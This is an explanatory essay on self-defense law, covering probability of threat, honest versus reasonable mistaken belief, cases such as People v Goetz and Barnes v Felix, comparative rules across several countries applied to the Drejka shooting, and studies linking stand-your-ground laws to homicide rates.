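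The calculation leaves out who is responsible for the threat. McMahan uses the philosopher Seth Lazar's term "morally weighted" harm, in which harm to a liable attacker counts for less. Nobody knows the right weight, but suppose a real attacker's death counts as 10 units and a harmless man's as 100. If *p* is the chance that the man is reaching for a gun, the expected harm is 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) from shooting now and 80*p* from waiting.

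| Chance of a gun | Waiting | Shooting, all deaths equal | Shooting, attacker's death discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 100 | 91 |
| 30% | 24 | 100 | 73 |
| 50% | 40 | 100 | 55 |
| 60% | 48 | 100 | 46 |
| 90% | 72 | 100 | 19 |
| 100% | 80 | 100 | 10 |

With the discount, shooting becomes the less harmful choice once the chance of a gun exceeds about 59%. At 10%, shooting would be the better choice only if she valued her own life more than eleven times as much as a harmless stranger's.

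The 59% figure depends on the assumptions behind it. If she could step behind a parked car and cut his chance of killing her from 80% to 20%, the threshold above which shooting is the better choice would rise to about 91%. If she had no cover but gave her own life double weight, the threshold would fall to 40%.

The Model Penal Code sets no probability threshold. Section 3.04 requires her to believe that deadly force is necessary. If the chance of a gun is 10%, she presumably believes that he probably has no gun, though she might still believe that she can't risk waiting to find out, and the Code does not settle whether that is enough. Its general definitions, in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, describe a reasonable belief as one that the actor is neither reckless nor negligent in holding. Both terms depend on a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", for which the Code also gives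 no figure. If she shoots when the chance of a gun is 60%, she takes a 40% risk of killing a harmless man. That risk is surely substantial, so the jury would be left with its original question of whether it was unjustifiable.

Philosophers have not filled the gap. Thomson explicitly sets aside cases in which the harm is only probable. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, complains that almost none of the large literature on self-defense addresses how probable an attack must be, even though defenders always act before the harm they mean to prevent. The gun is only one of several unknowns. Alexander (2013), in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, points out that a defender can't be certain what the attack would do, what alternatives exist or whether the attacker is culpable.

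A better estimate of the danger would not settle who is responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at someone and shouts "Time to die!" He poses no danger, but many people think a victim who shot him would not wrong him, because he deliberately created the fear. The man reaching for his phone did not try to frighten the woman, yet if she shoots him by mistake, he suffers for her error.

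Strong evidence doesn't remove this problem. McMahan imagines a homeowner who has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she takes aim at him. She may be blameless, since nobody could tell the brothers apart. But the twin has done nothing to lose his right to life, and on McMahan's view he may kill her to save himself. In *Enforcement Rights against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, Vallentyne (2022) also discusses attackers who are justifiably mistaken, and argues that the permissible response depends partly on how responsible they are for the harm.

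The basis for the woman's 10% estimate also matters. It could be a threat the man had just made, or it could be his race. Relying on race raises problems of bias that no choice of threshold can solve.

A specification could set a probability threshold, which the law does not, but a model would rarely have a reliable estimate to compare with it. "I thought he had a gun" could describe a belief held with 10% or 90% confidence, and a frightened person is unlikely to have estimated the chance before firing. It would be more useful to ask the user what they saw in the man's hand, what the man had said, and whether there was time to take cover.

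## The reasonable person: whose view of the danger counts

The woman in the parking lot has to decide whether to shoot before she can see what the man is reaching for. If she shoots him and it was his phone, a court will ask what she believed at that moment and, in most places, whether she had good reason to believe it.

The law judges a defender's belief and not the actual danger, because a defender can't always tell whether a danger is real. Suppose a robber points a pistol at a shop clerk and demands the money in the till. The clerk shoots him dead, and the pistol turns out to be a plastic replica. The clerk was never in danger, so he would have no defense under a test of actual danger. But nobody in his position could follow such a rule, because he had no way to find out that the gun was fake.

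Judging by belief can also count against a defender. If the clerk had shot a customer out of dislike, and the police then found that the customer had been about to draw a loaded gun, the clerk could not claim self-defense, because he didn't know about the danger. English juries, for example, must ignore dangers the defendant was unaware of.

New York's statutes on deadly force have never required the defender's belief to be correct. But until a revision that the legislature approved in 1965, the state's statutes on ordinary force, read literally, protected only people who were really under attack. Someone who punched a harmless stranger in mistaken self-defense could therefore be worse off legally than someone who shot him.

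### Three tests for a mistaken belief

Most American states require the defender to have a sincere and **reasonable belief** that he is in danger. A clerk who faces a realistic replica gun easily meets this test. If the terrified clerk instead mistakes a bright green water pistol for a real gun, his belief is honest but unreasonable, so he has at most imperfect self-defense, and only in states that recognize it.

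English law requires only an **honest belief** about the facts. The leading case is *R v Gladstone Williams* (1983). A man had seen a youth rob a woman and was struggling to hold him. Williams, who had not seen the robbery, thought the man was attacking the youth and punched him. The trial judge told the jury that Williams needed reasonable grounds for his mistake. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and held that a jury must judge a defendant by the facts as he believed them, even if his mistake was unreasonable.

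Section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 put this test into statute. The jury decides what the defendant honestly believed and then whether his force would have been reasonable if he had been right. He can't set his own standard for the force, so a clerk who thinks it fair to shoot shoplifters has no defense. He also can't rely on a mistake he made because he was voluntarily drunk. Whether a belief was reasonable still matters as evidence that he held it, since jurors may doubt that anyone really mistook a green water pistol for a gun.

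Under the Model Penal Code, an honest belief that deadly force is necessary is a defense to murder. But if the clerk was reckless in forming that belief, meaning he consciously ignored a serious risk of being wrong, a court can convict him of manslaughter. If he was negligent, meaning he failed to notice a risk he should have noticed, it can convict him of negligent homicide.

| What the clerk does | Reasonable belief (most American states) | Honest belief (England) | Model Penal Code |
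|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots a man who is pointing a realistic replica | Full defense | Full defense | Full defense |
| Honestly takes a green water pistol for a real gun and shoots | No full defense, but only manslaughter in some states | Full defense, if he was sober | Defense to murder, but possible guilt of manslaughter or negligent homicide |
| Knows that a shoplifter is harmless but thinks it fair to shoot him | No defense | No defense | No defense |

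The tests give different results only for the water pistol. The American rule can treat a frightened, careless clerk like someone who killed without any excuse, while the English rule acquits him even though his carelessness killed someone. The Code fits the punishment to the fault more closely, but jurors must sort mistakes into finer categories. A chatbot judging the case can tell the clerk both that he was honestly afraid and that he should have looked more carefully, because it doesn't have to choose between conviction and acquittal.

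### People v. Goetz

The best-known American ruling on reasonable belief is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v Goetz* (1986). On December 22, 1984, Bernhard Goetz sat down in a New York subway car near four young men, Troy Canty, Barry Allen, James Ramseur and Darryl Cabey. Two of them had screwdrivers inside their coats, which they said were for breaking into the coin boxes of video machines, but none of the four displayed a weapon. Canty approached Goetz, possibly with Allen beside him, and said "give me five dollars."

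Goetz stood up, drew an unlicensed pistol and fired four times. He hit Canty in the chest, Allen in the back and Ramseur in the arm and side. The fourth shot, at Cabey, missed. Goetz looked around and fired again at Cabey, who was now sitting on a bench. The bullet severed Cabey's spinal cord. All four survived, but Cabey was left paralyzed and with some brain damage.

Nine days later Goetz surrendered to the police in New Hampshire and made two taped statements. He said he had bought a gun in 1981 after being injured in a mugging, and had twice driven off assailants by showing a pistol. He said he was certain that none of the four had a gun, but he knew from Canty's smile that they wanted to "play with me," and he was afraid of being "maimed." He also said that he had meant to murder them, and that before the last shot he told Cabey, "You seem to be all right, here's another."

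A first grand jury indicted Goetz only for possessing weapons. A second one, which heard Canty and Ramseur testify, added charges of attempted murder, assault and reckless endangerment. One of its members had asked the prosecutor what "reasonably believes" meant in the self-defense statute. He replied that they should consider whether Goetz had acted as a reasonable man would in his situation. Two lower courts thought this answer was wrong and dismissed most of the new charges. They read the statute as requiring only that Goetz's beliefs be "reasonable to him."

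The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reinstated the charges. New York had modeled its statute on section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code but added "reasonably" before "believes", and the lower courts' reading gave that word almost no effect. The judges also warned that a purely subjective test would let citizens "set their own standards for the permissible use of force" and would free a person who killed because of a delusion.

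Goetz had argued that an objective test would force jurors to ignore his past. The court disagreed, and its answer is the most useful part of the ruling. A jury must consider the defendant's "situation", which includes:

- what he knew about the people confronting him, such as earlier acts of violence
- the physical attributes of everyone involved
- any past experience that could give him a reasonable basis for believing that someone meant to hurt or rob him, or that deadly force was necessary

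Jurors could therefore consider the mugging, but they still had to ask whether it gave Goetz good reason to expect violence from these four. It might have taught him how a robbery begins. If it had only made him afraid of young men on the subway, it would explain his fear without making it reasonable. Unusual timidity would not help him either, because the standard, as a state commission had written in 1937, was a man "of ordinary courage" in the defendant's circumstances. The ruling does not discuss race, although Goetz was white and the four were Black.

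In June 1987 the trial jury acquitted Goetz of everything except illegal possession of a weapon. The jurors could have applied the objective test and still reached that verdict, because New York allows deadly force against robbery if it is necessary, even without a fear of death, and the prosecution had to disprove his defense beyond a reasonable doubt. Goetz's own account makes the last shot much harder to defend, because he had just decided that Cabey seemed unhurt and he no longer described any threat from Cabey. The prosecutor had told the grand jurors to consider self-defense separately for each charge. A chatbot that heard the story should likewise judge the last shot separately from the first.

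New York courts still apply the ruling. In *People v Damanski* in 2007, a man serving ten years for assault argued that the judge had wrongly added an objective element to the test. The appeals court replied that the statute plainly has both a subjective and an objective part.

### What "reasonable" describes

Jurors who are told only to imagine a reasonable person could think of what most people would do or of what people ought to do. The two can differ sharply in a crisis, since most people might panic when a good person would wait.

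Scholars often associate the statistical view with Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 of a "certain average of conduct" that life in society requires. Its critics point out that average people sometimes behave badly. Shooting a stranger for knocking on the door at night would be wrong even if most people in a town would do it. Justice Stephen Breyer mocked the idea of a literal average by describing the average American as a married, working, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree. But under a purely prescriptive test, courts could convict people for lacking a level of calm and perceptiveness that almost nobody has.

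Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested which view ordinary people hold in two experiments with participants recruited online. In the first, 48 people estimated the reasonable amount of twenty things, such as the calories a person eats in a day or the books a person reads in a year. For 17 of the twenty, the reasonable amount fell between the average and ideal amounts that other people had estimated in an earlier study. In the second, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were on a jury, and 18 items followed the pattern. Tobia expected a third of the items to follow it by chance.

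Some of those items, such as servings of vegetables, have little to do with law, so for the third experiment Tobia wrote thirteen questions based on real legal standards. He divided 217 people into four groups, and each group estimated either the average, the ideal, the reasonable or the "legally reasonable" quantity. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean estimates were 17 weeks for the average, seven for the ideal and ten for the legally reasonable. On eleven of the thirteen items, the reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal, with or without the legal framing.

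Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is a hybrid concept, partly about what people do and partly about what they should do. Nearly all the reasonable amounts were on the side of the average ideal nearer to actual behavior. He also considers a simpler explanation, that people disagree about the ideal and compromise, but then the reasonable amounts should have been above and below the average ideal about equally often.

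The evidence is strongest for the general pattern. In the third experiment, people who judged reasonableness without a legal framing seemed to rely mostly on the ideal, and the extra effect of the average did not meet Tobia's strict threshold for significance. None of the questions concerned violence. If the pattern holds for fear, and people think the average person would shoot at a 30% chance of a gun while an ideal person would wait for 70%, their reasonable person would shoot at a probability somewhere in between. But a defender's fear, unlike a trial delay, usually doesn't come with a number.

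Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021) suggests that laypeople judge reasonableness more by what people usually do than by the economist's test of whether a precaution's benefits exceed its costs. Tobia's *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026) likewise concludes that the newer evidence favors an intermediate standard over both cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral test. A jury is therefore unlikely to decide the parking-lot case by comparing expected harms. A model that did so could reach a defensible answer, but it would not be applying the reasonable person standard as most jurors understand it.

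### People who react before they think

All three tests for mistakes assume that the defender believed something. In *Self-Defense: Reasonable Beliefs or Reasonable Self-Control?*, Simons (2008) writes that many defenders don't have time to form the beliefs that the law requires. Under American law, a self-defense claim typically depends on what the person believed about how serious the threat was, how much harm the response would do and whether there was a milder alternative. Someone hit from behind may have no belief about any of these.

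Simons gives the example of *Valentine v. Commonwealth*, a Virginia case from 1948. A woman was cutting flowers in her garden when a larger, stronger woman attacked her from behind. The defendant tried to ward off the blows and then struck back with her fists, forgetting she was still holding an open knife. The attacker died. The defendant may have had no belief about how dangerous her blows were. The court cleared her, but because it did not think self-defense fit, it had to call the death an accident in the course of lawful resistance.

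In *People v. Aponte*, a New York case from 1979, one of two men who had robbed the defendant at gunpoint earlier that day approached the defendant's car. The defendant pointed a gun at him, and the man ran, then spun around and pulled out his own gun. The defendant shot him dead. The prosecutor asked the defendant why he hadn't driven away, since the engine was running. He answered that he hadn't known the car was on and "wasn't really thinking at that time." Read strictly, this answer hurts his defense, because it suggests he never formed the belief that he had no alternative. An Alaska court treated a similar admission of panic as evidence against self-defense.

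Simons would give a full defense to people who lack some of these beliefs, as long as they showed reasonable self-control. They would still have to believe they faced imminent violence and act to defend themselves, so a pure reflex would not count. The law could then allow for fear and anger while still expecting some restraint. Simons suspects that juries already decide many cases this way.

Simons's test is vaguer than the one it would supplement. It is hard to say how much self-control a reasonable person has with a gun pointed at him, and jurors may approve of the reactions they can imagine having themselves. But Simons is right that the usual questions can distort the evidence. If a chatbot asks a shaken user what he believed about the alternatives, he may report a belief he formed only afterward. It is safer to ask what he saw, what he did and in what order. The chatbot should not treat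 "I wasn't thinking" as an admission of guilt.

### The reasonable officer

When someone sues an American police officer for using excessive force, courts compare the officer's conduct with that of a reasonable officer. The test comes from the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long line and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in, and Graham was injured while officers held him. The Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable seizures, requires force to be objectively reasonable from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene", without the benefit of hindsight.

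Unlike New York's self-defense statute, the test for police officers has no separate requirement of honest belief. It asks only whether the force was reasonable, regardless of whether the officer acted with malice or good intentions. Officers may also use force to make an arrest, whereas the man outside the bar may use it only to protect himself or someone else. A chatbot should therefore not apply the officer's test to a civilian.

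The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) settled how much of an encounter a court may consider. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls and told him to get out of the car. Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition back on, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. His head was above the roof, so he couldn't see inside. He fired twice, with the first shot coming two seconds after he stepped onto the sill. Barnes stopped the car and died.

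Barnes's mother sued. The lower courts applied a "moment of threat" rule, which limited them to considering those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because a man clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. One appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham, was bound by the rule but wrote that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered everything that led up to it.

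The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that courts must consider all the circumstances and may not put on "chronological blinders." The last moment will often matter most, but earlier events can show how a reasonable officer would have understood it, and they can help either side. In an earlier case, officers had shot a driver whose car had nearly stopped. The Court found the shooting justified partly because he had just led them on a five-minute chase at speeds that sometimes exceeded 100 miles per hour.

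The Court did not decide whether Felix was to blame for creating the danger by jumping onto the car, because the lower courts had never considered the issue. His lawyers argued that an officer who makes a mistake does not lose the right to defend himself. The justices sent the case back.

Private self-defense has more settled rules on this point, such as the one on initial aggressors, but stories told to a chatbot often leave out what led to the danger, as the lower courts did when they looked only at the two seconds before the shooting. A user who writes "he was driving off with me hanging on the side" has described a terrifying danger, but the chatbot still needs to ask how the user came to be hanging there.

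### Britain's new test for police misconduct

A recent change to the test for police officers in England and Wales shows how much can depend on whether a belief must be reasonable. In 2015 an officer known as W80 shot Jermaine Baker during an operation to stop a prison escape. W80 said he thought Baker was reaching for a gun. Baker was not holding one, though there was an imitation gun in the back of the car. The police watchdog wanted disciplinary proceedings because it considered W80's belief honest but unreasonable.

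Three courts disagreed about which test applied. The Divisional Court chose the criminal law test of honest belief. The Court of Appeal rejected both that test and the civil one and relied on the wording of the police standards. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court chose the civil law test, under which an officer could rely on a mistaken belief only if the mistake was reasonable.

The government reopened the question after a jury acquitted Martyn Blake, a London police officer, of murdering Chris Kaba. In October 2025, *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* advised a return to the criminal test. The UK government agreed, arguing that officers who make split-second decisions should not be penalized for genuine mistakes. An amendment in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026) sought to keep the requirement that a mistake be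 reasonable, and its supporters complained that ministers were making the change without public consultation.

The new test for police use of force took effect on June 30, 2026. According to *Police misconduct and use of force*, a summary by the law firm Weightmans, officers may use force only when they "honestly believe this to be necessary", and the force should still be necessary, proportionate and reasonable. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) sets out the old and new questions for disciplinary panels in its *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026). The main difference is that the old question refers to the circumstances as the officer "honestly and reasonably" believed them to be, and the new one drops "and reasonably." The IOPC still has to show misconduct only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal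 trial.

There was a good argument for the stricter test. Honest fear is a strong reason for a criminal court not to punish someone, but a disciplinary panel decides whether an officer should keep a job that may involve carrying a gun. An officer who makes unreasonable mistakes about danger may be unfit for that job without being a criminal. The government answered that fear of losing their careers could make officers hesitate when hesitation is dangerous.

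The old test still formally covered allegations that had come to light before June 30, but the IOPC decided that it would normally drop cases that depended on the reasonableness requirement. Blake's case was one of them, and in August the IOPC (2026) confirmed that he would no longer face disciplinary proceedings over Kaba's death.

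## How the rules differ between countries and between American states

Most American states require a defender's mistake to be reasonable, and England does not. Legal systems also differ on whether people must run from an attacker if they can, how much harm they may do to protect property, and how to treat a defender who uses too much force. One killing in Florida makes a good test case because a surveillance camera recorded it.

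On July 19, 2018, Michael Drejka confronted a woman who had parked in a space for disabled drivers outside a convenience store in Clearwater. Her boyfriend, Markeis McGlockton, came out of the store, walked up to Drejka and shoved him to the ground. Drejka drew a pistol while sitting on the pavement. McGlockton, who was unarmed, took a few steps back. Drejka then shot him once in the chest, only a few seconds after the shove, and killed him. Drejka told detectives he thought McGlockton was coming at him again.

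### Retreat, the castle doctrine and stand-your-ground laws

English common law required people to "retreat to the wall" before killing an attacker. The modern American version of this **duty to retreat** requires a person to withdraw before using deadly force if they can do so safely. The Model Penal Code applies the duty only when the defender knows that he can avoid using deadly force "with complete safety" by leaving. The duty does not apply to lesser force, such as a punch.

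The **castle doctrine** removes the duty to retreat for people in their own home, and a few states extend the doctrine to the workplace or the car. A **stand-your-ground law** removes the duty wherever a person is lawfully present.

Retreat is one of the alternatives that the necessity test covers. The taxi driver who could have driven away from a passenger with a knife had a milder way to save himself. Under a stand-your-ground law, jurors must disregard that alternative, but they must still decide whether he reasonably feared death or serious injury and whether less force than a gunshot would have stopped the passenger.

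American judges began to abandon the duty to retreat long before legislatures did. In 1876 the Supreme Court of Ohio wrote that a "true man" without fault need not flee, and a year later an Indiana court found "the tendency of the American mind" to be strongly against retreat. *Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?* (Cheng and Hoekstra, 2013) reproduces a classification of state laws just before Florida's 2005 reform, when 23 states still required retreat, 20 did not, and seven treated a chance to retreat as one factor among others.

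Today 38 states have stand-your-ground rules, 30 by statute and eight through court decisions or jury instructions. Eleven states require retreat. Eight of them are in the Northeast or just south of it (Maine, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Delaware and Maryland), and the other three are Minnesota, Nebraska and Hawaii. Wisconsin has no duty to retreat but lets jurors consider whether the defendant could have left. Other counts define the category differently. Stateline's *Stand-your-ground laws linked to higher homicide rates, new report finds* (2025) cites a count of at least 35 from RAND, an American research organization. That count includes laws that only extend the castle doctrine beyond the home.

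### Florida's 2005 statute

The Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill sb0436er* (2005) abolished the duty to retreat, among other major changes. A person who is attacked anywhere he has a right to be, and is not doing anything unlawful, may "meet force with force." He may use deadly force if he reasonably believes it necessary to prevent death, great bodily harm or a forcible felony.

The act also created a **presumption of fear**. Jurors normally decide whether a defendant had good reason to fear for his life. The act presumes that he did if he knew, or had reason to know, that the other person was breaking into a home or an occupied car or had already broken in. A homeowner who shoots a burglar in the hallway therefore doesn't have to show that the burglar looked dangerous. The presumption does not apply if the person shot was a lawful resident (unless a court had ordered him to stay away),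 if the shooter was using the home for something unlawful, or if the intruder was a police officer who had identified himself.

Finally, the act grants a person who used lawful force **immunity** from arrest, charges and civil lawsuits, as well as from conviction. Police may investigate, but they may not arrest the person without probable cause to believe the force was unlawful.

Florida has changed who bears the burden of proof when a defendant claims immunity before trial. In 2015 the Florida Supreme Court required defendants to show at a pretrial hearing that they were probably entitled to immunity. The legislature reversed this two years later, as a later opinion of the court on FindLaw recounts. Under the Florida Legislature's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), once a defendant makes a basic claim of self-defense, the prosecution has to overcome it by "clear and convincing evidence" before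 the case can go to a jury.

The county sheriff initially declined to arrest Drejka, citing immunity under the stand-your-ground law. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter more than three weeks later. A jury convicted him in August 2019, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The retreat rule had little to do with the verdict, though people still describe this as a stand-your-ground case. Drejka had just landed on the pavement and his attacker was standing over him. He couldn't easily have left in complete safety, so even New York would probably not have required him to retreat. The presumption of fear did not help him, because there had been no break-in. The jury had to decide whether he reasonably believed that he needed to shoot to prevent death or great bodily harm, and the video showed McGlockton backing away.

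### Germany and England

Section 32 of Germany's criminal code defines self-defense as the defense necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or someone else. It does not list the threats that justify deadly force or require courts to weigh the attacker's injury against the harm he threatened. If only a severe injury will stop the attack, the defender may generally inflict it.

Funk (2023) traces this severity to the traditional German view that a defender protects the legal order as well as himself, summed up in the maxim that "the right need not yield to the wrong." German courts have allowed force, though not always deadly force, in defense of property, honor, privacy and even the right to hunt. According to a 1923 textbook, an owner could shoot a man to keep a match.

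Since the Second World War, German courts and scholars have added "socio-ethical" limits to self-defense. A defender may not kill over a trifle, because the imbalance would be too extreme. He must also hold back, and get out of the way if he can, when the attacker is a small child or severely mentally ill, or when the defender provoked the attack. The boundary is hard to predict. Funk reports a rule of thumb that deadly force may be allowed once the property is worth more than 100 euros, which would cover most bicycles. Most American states would not let the owner with the broken leg shoot, but Funk identifies Texas as an exception, which permits deadly force in narrow circumstances against a thief escaping with property at night.

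German law is stricter about necessity than this suggests. A defender with a gun generally must first threaten to use it, then aim for the legs if he can, unless a warning or a less dangerous shot would leave him exposed. If he exceeds the limits of self-defense out of confusion, fear or fright, section 33 excuses him from punishment, but the excessive force remains unlawful.

English law imposes no duty to retreat, but jurors may consider whether the defendant could have retreated when they decide whether the force was reasonable. They must also allow for the pressure of the moment. In *Palmer v R*, the leading case from 1971, Lord Morris wrote that a person under attack cannot "weigh to a nicety" the exact measure of his response.

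In 2013, Parliament gave householders more leeway to use force. Someone who defends himself or others in a home against a person he believes is a trespasser automatically loses the defense only if his force was **grossly disproportionate**. If a frightened woman hits a burglar on the head with a poker when a shout might have driven him off, jurors may find the blow disproportionate and still acquit her. If she keeps hitting him after he has passed out, they probably won't acquit her. The High Court held in 2016 that force below the grossly disproportionate level isn't automatically lawful, because the jury still has to decide whether it was reasonable in the circumstances.

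In England, a defender outside the home who kills with more force than was reasonable, and who meant to kill or seriously injure, is guilty of murder unless a partial defense applies, such as a loss of self-control through fear of serious violence.

### Canada and China

Canada replaced its old self-defense provisions, which were notoriously complicated, with a short test that took effect in 2013. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, the accused must have believed on reasonable grounds that someone was using or threatening force, must have acted to defend himself or another person, and must have acted reasonably in the circumstances. To apply the third requirement, a court has to consider a list of factors, including:

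- the nature of the force or threat
- how imminent the force was, and whether the accused had other ways to respond
- the accused's role in the incident
- whether anyone used or threatened to use a weapon
- the size, age, gender and physical capabilities of the people involved
- their history with each other
- whether the response was proportionate

In much of American law, imminence, retreat and proportionality are separate requirements. In Canada, a jury weighs them together as factors, so weak evidence on one does not necessarily defeat the defense.

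The Supreme Court of Canada explained the third factor in *R v Khill* (2021). Peter Khill, a former army reservist, woke at night at his home near Hamilton, Ontario, and saw that the dashboard lights of his truck were on. He loaded a shotgun, crept outside and found Jon Styres leaning into the truck. Khill shouted at him to put his hands up, then shot him twice, killing him. Khill testified that Styres had turned and seemed to point a gun, but Styres had no gun.

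A jury acquitted Khill. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors to consider Khill's role in the incident. The majority held that a person's role includes all his relevant conduct throughout the incident, even if none of it was unlawful or provocative. Jurors therefore had to consider that Khill could have called the police and stayed indoors, and that he had created the confrontation in which he felt he had to shoot. Another jury later convicted him of manslaughter.

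This is much broader than the American rule on initial aggressors, which usually concerns people who started or provoked a fight. It resembles the U.S. Supreme Court's approach to police shootings in *Barnes v. Felix*, but the Court did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him.

Article 20 of China's Criminal Law protects a person who harms someone to stop an ongoing unlawful infringement of personal, property or other rights. If he "clearly" exceeds the necessary limit and causes serious harm, he is criminally responsible, but the court must reduce his punishment or waive it. A third paragraph removes the limit for defense against an ongoing violent crime that seriously endangers personal safety, such as murder, robbery, rape or kidnapping, so even killing the attacker isn't excessive.

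The middle category can greatly shorten a sentence. In 2017 a Chinese appeals court cut Yu Huan's sentence from life to five years after finding that he had acted in defense but gone too far. He had stabbed several debt collectors, one fatally, after they confined and humiliated him and his mother.

A case from August 2018 shows how broadly Chinese authorities can interpret "ongoing." In the city of Kunshan, a driver named Liu Hailong quarreled with a cyclist, Yu Haiming, fetched a long knife from his car and struck him with it. Liu lost his grip on the knife, and Yu seized it, slashed him several times and chased him as he ran back toward the car. Liu died. The police dropped the case within days, and China's top prosecutors later made it a guiding case. They considered the attack still in progress because Liu had tried to get the knife back and might have been running to the car for another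 weapon. Official guidance from 2020 likewise treats an interrupted attack as ongoing if the attacker could realistically resume it.

### The Drejka case under six laws

The table applies each law to what the camera recorded. Only the Florida result is a real verdict.

| Law | Question on which the case depends | Deciding fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Did Drejka reasonably believe he had to shoot to prevent imminent death or great bodily harm? | McGlockton had stepped back | Manslaughter conviction |
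| New York (duty to retreat) | The same, and did he know he could leave in complete safety? | McGlockton had stepped back; Drejka was on the ground | Probably a conviction, but not for failing to retreat |
| Germany | Was the attack still under way, and would something milder have ended it? | McGlockton moved back once the gun came out | Probably a conviction, perhaps only for negligent killing if Drejka misread the danger |
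| England | What did Drejka honestly believe McGlockton was about to do? | Drejka's state of mind when he fired | Acquittal if he may honestly have expected a deadly attack; otherwise probably a conviction |
| Canada | Was the shot reasonable in light of the whole incident? | Drejka started the quarrel and answered a shove with a bullet | Probably a conviction |
| China | Could McGlockton realistically have resumed the attack, and did it seriously endanger Drejka? | He was unarmed and had stepped back | Probably a conviction, with a reduced sentence if the attack counted as ongoing |

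England is the outlier because the verdict there would depend largely on what Drejka believed, which the video of McGlockton stepping backward can't show directly. Jurors who watched it might still doubt that Drejka believed he was about to be killed. But if they thought he might have believed it, they couldn't convict him merely because a calmer man would have seen that the danger was over. He would have faced a separate charge for the pistol, since English law bans almost all private possession of handguns.

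If McGlockton had kept coming, Drejka's defense in Florida would have been much stronger, because a man on the ground can reasonably fear a kick to the head. A German court would still ask whether Drejka could have shouted a warning or fired at the legs. A Canadian jury would still consider that he had picked an argument with a stranger over a parking space while carrying a gun. A Chinese court would have to decide whether an unarmed man's attack was serious enough to remove the limit on force.

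A model judging this story therefore needs the direction McGlockton was moving before it needs the location of the shooting. "He shoved me to the ground and I shot him" omits that direction, which is the most important fact in four of the six rows.

Funk uses comparisons of this kind to argue that American self-defense law is well within the international mainstream. He points out that England, Germany, France, Japan, Indonesia and several other countries also have no categorical duty to retreat. He is right about that, and right to separate the law of self-defense from the availability of guns. But the comparison hides a difference, because jurors in England and Canada may count a safe exit against a defendant who didn't use it, whereas a stand-your-ground statute like Florida's is meant to stop jurors from doing so.

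### What stand-your-ground laws did to killings

Supporters of these laws expected them to protect people, and critics expected them to make arguments more likely to end in killings. Researchers can't settle who was right by comparing Florida with New York, because the two states differ in too many other ways.

Cheng and Hoekstra, two economists at Texas A&M University, compared changes instead, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose killings rise by 2% in states that pass a law and fall by 6% in similar states that don't. If killings would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups, the law accounts for a rise of roughly 8%. The economists used FBI crime data from 2000 to 2010, when 21 states removed the duty to retreat in at least some places outside the home, and mainly compared states within the same region.

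"Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?" found about 8% more murders and nonnegligent manslaughters in states that strengthened their self-defense laws, or roughly 600 additional deaths a year across those states. Burglary, robbery and aggravated assault did not fall. Car theft, which the laws should not affect, did not change, so a general rise in crime is an unlikely explanation for the additional deaths.

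The main objection is that some of the additional killings may have been lawful self-defense that the police wrongly reported as crimes. Cheng and Hoekstra tested this and concluded that misreporting probably didn't explain all of them, though it could have. Their study also can't isolate the effect of abolishing the duty to retreat, because states often made other changes in the same act. Of the 21 states, 17 abolished the duty everywhere, 13 added a presumption of fear and 18 removed civil liability.

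In a 2017 study of Florida alone, David Humphreys and colleagues used an **interrupted time series**, which projects the earlier trend in monthly deaths forward to detect any jump when the law takes effect. Homicides rose by 24% and firearm homicides by 32%. Four comparison states without such a law showed no similar jump, and neither did suicides in Florida. But with only one state, it is hard to rule out another cause in Florida at about the same time, and the result may not apply elsewhere.

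*Analysis of “Stand Your Ground” Self-defense Laws and Statewide Rates of Homicides* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe, Humphreys and colleagues, 2022) suggests that Florida was unusual. This national study used death records from 1999 to 2017 to compare 23 states that passed such laws with 18 that had none. Homicides rose by 7.8% and firearm homicides by 8.0%, while a second method gave increases of about 10% and 11%. Suicides again did not change. Estimated increases ranged from 16% to 34% in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Missouri, but Texas, Arizona, Michigan and several other states showed no significant change.

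These figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the laws. The average monthly homicide rate in the 23 states was 0.54 per 100,000 people before the laws and 0.55 afterward, so most of the estimated increase is a predicted decline that did not occur. Death certificates also count lawful killings as homicides, so some of the increase could be killings that the legislatures meant to permit. But Cheng and Hoekstra found a rise of about the same size in FBI figures that leave out killings the police consider justified, so it is hard to attribute the whole increase to lawful self-defense.

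The economist Erdal Tekin reports in Vital City's *Stand Your Ground Laws and Women's Safety* that he and Chandler McClellan estimated a somewhat smaller increase of about 30 homicides a month, again with no detectable drop in burglary, robbery or assault.

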